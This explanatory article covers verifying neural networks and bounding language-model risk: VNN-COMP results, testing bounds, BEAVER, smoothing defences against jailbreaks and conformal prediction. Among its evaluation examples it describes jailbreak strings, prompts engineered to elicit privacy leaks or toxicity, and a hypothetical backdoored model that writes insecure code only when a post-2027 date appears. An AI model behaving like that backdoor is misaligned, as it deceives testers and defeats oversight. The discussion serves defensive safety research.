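If we knew which neurons were active, we could replace each active neuron with its total and each inactive one with 0. The network would then reduce to a formula that only multiplies inputs by fixed numbers and adds them up. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, is very good at deciding whether such a formula can break a given limit.

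Different inputs activate different neurons. Each neuron is either active or inactive, so *n* neurons give up to 2^*n* cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

A cleverer method might avoid going through the cases, but probably not for every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Finding a counterexample is in this class because checking one only takes a run of the network. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

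They showed this by turning a type of logic puzzle, known as 3-SAT, into a network. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is false", and the question is whether any choice of true and false meets all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "*c* is false" becomes 1 − *c*. If the three parts of a condition have the values *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, a single ReLU can compute

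*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

The result for each condition is 1 if at least one part of it is true and 0 if none is. If the puzzle has 50 conditions, the network adds up the 50 results, and the total reaches 50 only if the chosen inputs meet every condition. Some extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether the network ever outputs 50 can therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

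Nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. If they are right, every complete verifier will take impossibly long on some networks. But the theorem is about the worst case, and the networks that people train for a purpose may be much easier to verify than networks built out of logic puzzles. Only experiments can show how hard they are in practice.

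### Bounds from ranges and from lines

Of the ways to prove something about a network, bound propagation takes the least computation. The verifier starts with the range of each input, calculates a range for every neuron in the first layer, uses those to calculate ranges for the second layer, and continues to the output. If the final range lies within *Y*, the set of outputs the property allows, the verifier has proved the property.

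Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Take a tiny network that computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

for *x* between −1 and 1. The first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and so does the second, so the verifier concludes that *y* is between 0 and 2. But the network simply removes the minus sign from *x*, and *y* never exceeds 1. The statement "*y* is at most 1.5" is therefore true, but intervals can't prove it. They lose the information that both neurons receive the same *x* and can't both output 1. In a deep network, such losses happen at every layer and later weights multiply them, until the range at the output is often too wide to prove anything.

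One remedy is to split the input range in two. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs 0, so *y* is between 0 and 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, and *y* is again between 0 and 1. These two cases cover every input, and *y* is below 1.5 in both, which proves the statement.

Another remedy is to keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. CROWN, a method from 2018, does this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, which is called a linear relaxation. Suppose a neuron's total *z* can be anything from *l*, which is negative, to *u*, which is positive. Then

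α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are (*x* + 1)/2 for the first ReLU and (1 − *x*)/2 for the second. When the verifier adds them, *x* cancels out and the sum is exactly 1. So the lines prove that *y* is at most 1, without any splitting.

The lower limit depends on the choice of α. With α = 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, *y* is at least *x*, which may be as low as −1. With α = ½ for both, *x* cancels out again and *y* is at least 0, which is the true minimum. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good values of α by adjusting them step by step, much as training adjusts a network's weights. A poor choice of α makes the limit less useful but still true, so the search can't make the verifier unsound.

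Lines can fall short as well. Consider

*f* = ReLU(*x* + 0.5) − ReLU(*x*)

for *x* between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5. Intervals give an upper limit of 1.5, and lines with the best possible α give 0.75, so neither can prove that *f* is at most 0.6. But if the verifier splits at *x* = 0 and uses lines on each half, it gets 0.5 on both. Intervals could prove the statement too, but they would need 10 slices to do it.

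### Branch and bound

The strongest verifiers combine bounding and splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. They first look for a counterexample, usually by starting at some input in *X* and repeatedly changing it slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to violating the property. If they don't find one, they compute bounds. If the bounds don't prove the property, they split the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating the cases where one ReLU is active and inactive separately. They repeat the process on each part, and stop splitting a part once its bounds prove the property there. The property is proved once it has been proved for every part.

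For a ReLU network, splitting the problem into cases can make a verifier complete as well as sound. In the worst case, the verifier keeps splitting until every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, and the simplex method can then settle each case exactly. The developers of PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, claim that it is both sound and complete on ReLU networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

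A complete verifier could still take longer than the age of the universe, but splitting one neuron often settles many others. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, extends the simplex method. It lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the mismatch, and splits the neuron only after five repairs. The researchers often found that after splitting about a tenth of the neurons, the rest could no longer switch between active and inactive. They proved the hardest property for 41 networks, which took 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days in total. The program ran out of time on another four networks.

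Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers each had four hours per question to answer eight simple questions about two of the networks. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The best of the other solvers answered three.

Verifiers have since become far faster. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 standard questions about ACAS Xu in less than two minutes each, including those that Reluplex had failed to answer. The fastest tools needed about two seconds for many of them.

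### The 2026 competition

These figures come from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The competition had 30 benchmarks, which are sets of related problems, with 3,618 instances in all. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits within a benchmark were normally meant to add up to no more than six hours.

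A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing if it stops without an answer or runs out of time, and −150 points for a wrong answer. One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 right ones, and a guess raises the tool's expected score only if it is more than 93.75 per cent likely to be right. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

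α,β-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois develops, came first, as it had in 2025. It combines CROWN's lines with branch and bound and runs on graphics cards, which can compute bounds for many parts of a problem at once. It scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 in the main track, where it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent. Of these, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. In the smaller second track it solved all 245.

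Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, ahead of PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Two researchers at Stony Brook University, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It solved 3,108 instances in the main track and received no penalty for a wrong answer. This supports the expectation of Ammann and others that AI will help build verification tools, at least where researchers already understand the methods and can test the result.

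A deliberately plain entry called SuperSimple shows how much branch and bound contributes by leaving it out. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if none of these settles the question. It solved 1,551 instances in the main track, about half as many as the winner. On one benchmark of malware classifiers it solved 149 of 150, so simple methods are enough for some networks. But it proved none of the 200 properties in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose designers had removed everything that CROWN alone could prove.

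The 94 per cent is partly a result of how people choose the problems. One benchmark with a tiny network supplies almost a third of the instances in the main track, and designers tend to pick networks and time limits that give the tools a chance. The results for single benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN |
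|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGGNet16 photos | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its number of parameters. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet16 and only 62 per cent of those of the transformers. This is partly because the transformers' designers had again removed the easy cases. But transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and these are harder to enclose between lines. The designers had to cut the transformers down to two or three layers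 to make the problem manageable.

### Wrong answers

Verifiers have bugs like other software, so a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. A new tool called Agate gave the most, 955. Its developer traced many of these to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, so those answers aren't evidence that it proved false statements. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, a tool called nnenum gave 58, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

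The actual number of false proofs could be higher, because usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, and accept its answer only if it supplies a counterexample that works. This is reasonable, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, whereas the tools don't yet have to supply their proofs in a form that others can check. But it means a tool that wrongly reports a proof is penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

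ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, may have benefited from this. It reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the overall winner. The designers of that benchmark removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. It might be better at transformers than the other tools, but its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

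Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One uses the construction from the NP-completeness proof to turn 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks. SuperSimple got 14 of them wrong. The other contains networks with counterexamples that the designers made hard to find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers there, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer there. Vibecheck made no detected mistakes on either benchmark, which is good evidence that it works but doesn't prove it.

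The organisers eventually want to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, a buyer told that a network is "proved" robust has to allow for the chance that the verifier was wrong, just as Ord and colleagues would allow for a flaw in a safety argument.

### How little of the input space the proofs cover

A correct proof applies only to the inputs in *X*, which for most image networks are a tiny fraction of all possible images. The vision transformers classify photos that consist of 3,072 numbers, each a brightness from 0 to 255. The properties allow each number to change by at most 1. In whole steps, that gives up to about 10^1465 different images around each photo. Nobody could test them one by one, so a proof that covers them all is an achievement. But there are about 10^7398 possible images of that size. The images around one photo all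 look the same to a person, and a proof about one photo of a cat doesn't apply to another photo of the same cat.

Some properties in a benchmark about indoor robots allow the camera to move by only 0.01 millimetres or turn by only 0.00025 degrees. A robot driving across a room goes outside that range almost immediately.

A network can also be perfectly robust around a photo that it classifies incorrectly. For example, a network that labels every photo a cat is robust everywhere. The two vision transformers classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test photos correctly.

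Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, for example by penalising wide interval bounds during training. This usually makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six such networks, each checked on 10,000 test photos with up to 1,000 seconds per photo. One network classifies 84 per cent of the photos correctly, and for 66 per cent of all the photos α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness steps alters the correct answer. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57 and 35 per cent. Of the 60,000 checks, about 3,000 ran out of time.

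ACAS Xu avoids some of these problems because it has only five inputs. A range for each input can describe a large and meaningful set of situations, such as every encounter with a slow aircraft far away. When a network has thousands of inputs, a set simple enough to write down tends to be either tiny or full of inputs that would never occur, such as images of random coloured dots.

The sentence classifiers have this second problem. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30. A small network then decides from these 30 numbers whether, for example, a user is asking if she is talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier then checks whether the small network gives the same answer for every point in the box. It found counterexamples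 in 61 per cent of the cases, but a counterexample need not correspond to any sentence that somebody could type. Its proofs don't apply to rewordings that land outside the box, and they cover only the small network, not whether the much larger language model represents the sentence sensibly.

Frontier models are far beyond the sizes in the competition. GPT-3, which is six years old, has about 1,300 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and 2.5 million times as many as the vision transformers. Faster computers and better bounds will narrow the gap, as they did for ACAS Xu. But a developer who could verify a network of any size would still have to say what *X* and *Y* are. For a chatbot, *X* would have to contain the prompts that people might actually write, which don't lie close to a few known examples, and nobody has a formal definition of harm from which to construct *Y*. (Text generators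 do allow some narrower guarantees, which researchers obtain by other methods.)

### Rounding

Because computers round numbers, the order of additions can change a sum. In the format that most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. If a network computes this sum and the specification requires an output of at most 0.6, the network passes or fails depending on the order. That order can differ between two graphics cards or two versions of the same software.

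Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. The verifier may round an upper limit down, so that it reports a proof where exact arithmetic would give none. Or it may correctly analyze a network with exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds at every step and produces a slightly different output. Both errors are usually tiny, but a network performs millions of additions, and an attacker can search for inputs where a tiny error changes the answer.

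Katz and colleagues chose ordinary rounded arithmetic for Reluplex because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it exceeded one millionth. They say this increases confidence in the results but "does not guarantee soundness". So their results about ACAS Xu aren't quite proofs in the strict sense.

Allowing for rounding caused a related problem in the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples with inputs slightly outside the limits. But a property can be true within the limits and false just outside them, so one tool could prove it, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run each counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the target by no more than 0.0001,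 the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to mark other tools wrong. Ladner and colleagues admit that, for inputs right on the border, whether a counterexample is valid still depends on the software that runs the network.

Developers can deal with both errors if they accept a slower or less precise verifier. To prevent the first, the verifier rounds every upper limit up and every lower limit down, so its ranges may be too wide but never too narrow. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under rounding in this sense, but in 2026 they claimed this only for ordinary processors, and the version they entered that year could also use a graphics card. For the second, the developer can leave a margin. If the specification requires an output of at most 0.6, the verifier can be used to prove that the ideal network never exceeds 0.59. The real network then meets the requirement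 if an engineer shows that rounding can't shift the output by more than 0.01, regardless of the order in which the computer adds numbers.

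## What can be guaranteed about a language model's outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because software draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if the first token has a 0.4 probability of being "No", and the response then has a 0.5 probability of ending, the one-word answer "No" has a probability of 0.2.

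The probability of a bad response to a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the bad responses. Nobody can compute this sum by listing every bad response, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^160 responses of 32 tokens. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the probability is also hardly ever exactly zero. A guarantee about a language model on its own is therefore normally an upper bound, such as "the probability of a bad response to this prompt is at most 1 in 1,000".

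Somebody also has to decide which responses are bad. Researchers usually leave this to a program, such as a filter for forbidden words or a second neural network trained to recognise abuse, so the guarantee covers only what that program flags.

### What a clean record shows

The simplest way to get a bound is to draw many responses and check them. If a developer draws *n* responses independently and finds nothing wrong with any of them, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is the failure rate *p* at which such a clean record would have a 5 per cent chance:

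(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes about half as many trials again, for a total of 4.6/*p*, where *p* is the bound. A single failure in *n* trials raises the 95 per cent bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

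A company that serves a language model can afford to generate three million short responses. But a popular chatbot answers far more requests than that, and the developer cares about the chance that any of them leads to disaster. Suppose this chance has to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. By the same formula, the developer needs 3/0.0001, or 30,000, years' worth of conversations without a disaster. This number is the same however busy the chatbot is, because a busier chatbot accumulates conversations faster but also needs a lower chance of disaster in each one.

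Engineers ran into this limit long before chatbots existed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control program whose chance of failing on a 10-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such a program fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. The requirement is reasonable because at ten times that rate, or one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

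Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 16 days. An AI system that makes one important decision a month might qualify, if somebody could supply realistic test cases and check the answers at that speed.

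Repairing faults as they appear doesn't get around the limit. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08 per cent after they removed six. At that rate of improvement, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and the remaining ones cause failures less often and so take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

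A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly only the tests run since the last repair count as evidence. This is a bigger problem for language models than for ordinary programs because another round of training can change every parameter, so the 3 million clean responses from last month's version are not a sample of this month's outputs.

Littlewood and Strigini also work out what somebody should expect who begins with no idea of the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

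*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9 per cent. To be more confident, a tester needs other grounds for trusting the system. For example, someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must believe before testing that the odds are roughly even.

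Developers can combine two modest test results into a strong one only if the failures are independent. Suppose tests show that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, and that a separate filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers. If their failures are independent, fewer than one in a million requests will lead to a dangerous answer that gets past the filter. But when different teams wrote programs for the same task in experiments, combining the programs improved reliability by much less than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being hard for everybody. A request that causes the chatbot to fail may well cause the filter to fail too.

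### What breaks the bound

The formula assumes that the test responses are random draws from the same source as the responses people will get later. If 1 per cent of real requests are in a language that the testers left out, and the model fails on 10 per cent of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000 however many clean trials it has passed. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another. The failure rate can also depend on the model's settings. Nazeri and colleagues drew responses to the same prompt from the same model at two temperatures (the temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens) and saw no harmful responses at 0.7 but four at 1.0.

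An adversary deliberately breaks the assumption. Suppose that one prompt in a billion reliably gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Three million random prompts have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. Attackers can also repeat a prompt that works only occasionally. If it produces a dangerous answer 1 time in 1,000, sending it 3,000 times gives a 95 per cent chance of getting one, by the same arithmetic that made 3,000 clean trials reassuring. Attackers also learn from failure, and Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* that someone who keeps revising a prompt changes the probability of success with each attempt, which invalidates the standard estimate.

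The bound also fails if the model behaves differently in testing than in use. Suppose a model writes secure code unless the prompt mentions a date after 2027. Testers who never mention such a date can draw a billion clean responses, and the formula will give them a bound of 3 in a billion. That bound applies only to prompts like theirs. More trials of this kind don't help, because the error isn't due to chance. Someone would have to know what the model reacts to, or look for it by some means other than counting responses.

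### Adding up the probabilities with BEAVER

A language model calculates probabilities, so people who have its parameters don't need to estimate them from random draws. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that uses these probabilities to bound how likely the response to a given prompt is to meet a given rule.

BEAVER treats the possible responses as a tree. The root is the empty response, every branch adds a token, and each branch has the probability that the model will begin its response that way. The program then repeats these steps:

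1. It picks the open branch with the highest probability.
2. If that branch is a complete response, it checks the response against the rule and adds its probability to a "safe" or a "violating" total.
3. If the branch is incomplete, it runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and replaces the branch with its continuations.

BEAVER stops when every open branch is less likely than a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of model runs.

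The safe, violating and open parts always add up to 1. Suppose BEAVER has shown that 0.90 of the probability is safe and 0.02 is violating, which leaves 0.08 open. The probability of a safe response must then lie between 0.90, if all the open branches violate the rule, and 0.98, if they are all safe. These bounds have no confidence level because BEAVER does not sample at random.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list some files by writing a command. The rule forbids deleting files, changing who may use them, or mentioning the password file. The command begins with `ls` with probability 0.60, `echo` with probability 0.15, and `rm` with probability 0.12. The first two are harmless, but `rm` deletes files. BEAVER explores `ls` first because it is the most likely, and finds two complete commands there, both safe, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.18.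 It then explores `echo` and `rm`. After eight runs of the model, 0.58 of the probability is safe, 0.09 is violating and 0.33 is open, so the probability of a safe response lies between 0.58 and 0.91. If BEAVER had counted every response as violating as soon as a forbidden word appeared, the upper bound would have been 0.83.

This is a form of branch and bound, with probabilities in place of ranges. Taking the most likely branch first is the best possible order in one sense. A continuation can't be more likely than its beginning, so a verifier that has to settle everything above the tolerance must open every beginning above it, and BEAVER opens exactly those. There are far fewer of them than 10^160. At a tolerance of 0.001, fewer than 1,000 beginnings of any given length can have a higher probability, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For responses of up to 32 tokens,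 the program therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs.

### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five publicly downloadable models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, giving each one 300 prompts for each of three tasks. In the privacy task, a response was a violation if it contained one of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the company Enron. In the coding task, it was a violation if it continued a program with code that matched a known insecure pattern. In the toxicity task, it was a violation if a classifier called Detoxify gave the response, or any opening part of it, a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Responses could be up to 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

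A prompt counts as risky if the model violates the rule with a probability above 10 per cent, and as safe otherwise. If the lower bound on that probability is below 10 per cent and the upper bound is above it, the prompt is left undecided. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe and left undecided.

| Model | Privacy (risky / safe / open) | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) | Toxicity (risky / safe / open) |
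|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER certified 2,329 of the 4,500 cases as risky and 1,073 as safe, and left 1,098 undecided. It took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity. Size didn't make the models safer. The smallest model had the most prompts certified safe for toxicity, and the largest had the most certified risky for code.

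Every prompt behind these figures combined a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. Some instructions told the model that it was repairing corrupted records, and others told it to prefer rude language. A hit in the privacy task doesn't necessarily mean that the model had memorised an address, since some addresses can be guessed from the person's name and the other examples in the prompt.

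The 300 prompts for each task were drawn at random from a collection of 4,096 to 10,000, so the results also support statistical estimates for the whole collection. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the 10,000 privacy prompts are risky for each of the five models. The method gives no matching guarantee of safety, because it counts open prompts as not risky.

### What "certified safe" is worth

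A prompt that BEAVER certifies as safe may still produce a violation one time in ten. By the formula for clean trials, 30 responses without a violation would support the same conclusion with 95 per cent confidence. BEAVER's advantage is certainty, which matters to somebody who checks hundreds of prompts and would otherwise expect a few wrong verdicts.

To certify a risk below 1 in 1,000, BEAVER would have to get the open part below 0.001. That is very hard at the setting the researchers used, where the software draws from the model's full range of probabilities. On Qwen3-4B's coding prompts, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 28 times as many runs but reduced the average open part only from 0.39 to 0.15. If that trend continued, getting to 0.001 would take hundreds of billions of runs per prompt. Sampling would need about 96,000 runs, one for each token in 3,000 clean responses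 of 32 tokens.

A certificate is easier to obtain if the software samples only from the most likely tokens, as many products do. With one such setting, the average open part fell to 0.011 after about 300 runs, and only 9 of the 300 coding prompts stayed open. But the certificate holds only for that setting, and anyone who downloads the model can change it.

BEAVER is more useful for showing that a prompt is risky, since a few likely violations are enough. Wadhwa and colleagues report that it certified 281 toxicity prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while a verifier based on sampling certified 52. This comparison overstates BEAVER's advantage, because the sampling verifier added up the exact probabilities of the different responses it drew but ignored the share of responses that were toxic. The budget allowed about 75 responses per prompt, and on average at least 68 per cent of Gemma's probability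 went to toxic text. For most prompts, counting the toxic responses would therefore have shown a rate above 10 per cent with high confidence.

The short responses are a more serious limitation. Thirty-two tokens are about two sentences, and the program treats a response that reaches the limit as complete, so anything harmful after that point doesn't count. Longer responses have more possible wordings, each less likely, so the open part grows. Many current models also write pages of reasoning before they answer. For these, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed. With the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, the draft code in 164 samples passed the security check, but BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 80 of them. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the line with the flaw, so people who read only the reasoning would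 have missed it.

The guarantee is also only as good as the rule. In the toxicity task, "safe" means that Detoxify rarely flags the output as toxic, and Detoxify can be wrong. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the score that counts as toxic from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number certified as risky for another Llama model from 243 to 201. The results also aren't perfectly repeatable, because the software that runs the models gives slightly different probabilities each time. Two identical runs of BEAVER differed on three to six of 300 verdicts.

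BEAVER needs the model's probabilities for every token, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service. The company could run it, though, and publish the results.

Nazeri and colleagues look for harmful responses more directly. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless responses, then push the model in the harmful direction while it writes. They add up the probabilities that the *unmodified* model gives each harmful response they find, so the total can't exceed the true probability of harm. This gives a guaranteed minimum risk for one prompt, and a useless direction only lowers that minimum. The method can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. It certified fewer prompts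 as risky than BEAVER did for both models they tried, for example 20 against 47 for Gemma's toxicity prompts, though Nazeri and colleagues' own version might have done better.

### Voting over altered prompts

BEAVER examines one prompt at a time, but an attacker can change the prompt. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for all the inputs near a given one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed it for images in 2019, according to *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026). Their system makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer.

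A small change to the photo shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The new cloud largely overlaps the old one, so the votes can't change much. If the winning answer gets a share *q* of the votes, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, no change smaller than

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*q*)

can make it lose its majority. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the photo. With σ = 0.5, a 90 per cent vote gives a radius of 0.64, and a 99 per cent vote gives 1.16. The system can only estimate *q* by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. But it works for a network of any size, because nobody has to follow ranges through the layers. It also covers only the answer that wins the vote, and the network on its own may be as fragile as before.

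Words are harder to blur than brightness values because they can't be adjusted by a small amount, as a number can. A defence called SmoothLLM therefore alters a share of the prompt's characters at random. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks consist of a forbidden request followed by apparent gibberish that an attacker's program has found by trial and error. SmoothLLM makes several altered copies of the prompt, runs the model on each, and goes with the majority.

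*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the guarantee. If each altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with a probability of α, independently of the others, then the probability that at least half of *N* copies fail is

the sum, for *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*, of C(*N*, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*)

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With α = 0.8 and 11 copies, the defence works 98.8 per cent of the time. To calculate α, the proof assumes that the gibberish stops working once *k* or more of its characters have changed. Then α is mostly the chance that at least *k* of the random changes land in the gibberish, which depends only on the lengths involved.

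This assumption rarely holds in practice, according to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025). In its experiments, altering more characters in real attacks reduced their success rate gradually, not suddenly to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with *k* or more altered characters still works with a probability of at most ε, and derives a new bound from measured values. This bound is more realistic, but the measurements come from two known kinds of attack, so it doesn't cover a new kind. For example, a prompt that wraps a request in a persuasive story may be just as persuasive with a few typing errors.

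*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives an analysis that applies to smoothing defences in general and presents one that works on closed models, since it only has to send prompts and read the answers. The paper reports good results even against attackers who adapt to the defence. As with SmoothLLM, the word "guaranteed" needs care, because someone who can only send prompts has to estimate how often an altered copy of a prompt disarms an attack, and that estimate applies only to the attacks they tried.

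The guarantee for images covers every change within the radius, but SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only prompts whose attack string is as fragile as the proof assumes. Neither guarantee rules out a harmful answer to a question that nobody has tampered with.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past examples into a guarantee about the next one. Developers mostly use it to make a language model's answers more reliable, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A program splits an answer into claims, scores each claim for how trustworthy it looks, and deletes those below a cut-off. The statistical method determines the cut-off.

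Suppose a developer has answers to 99 medical questions, and doctors have marked every false claim in them. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed all the false claims. She sorts the 99 cut-offs from low to high and adopts the 90th. If the next question comes from the same source, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The adopted cut-off therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being high enough to remove every false claim from that answer.

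The argument doesn't depend on how the language model works or how good the scores are. With poor scores, the cut-off ends up so high that the program deletes many true claims too, and even deleting everything would count as avoiding false claims. Some methods then ask a language model to make the remaining text read smoothly, which can reintroduce false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* proposes drawing whole answers from the region where confidence is high, so that there is less to repair.

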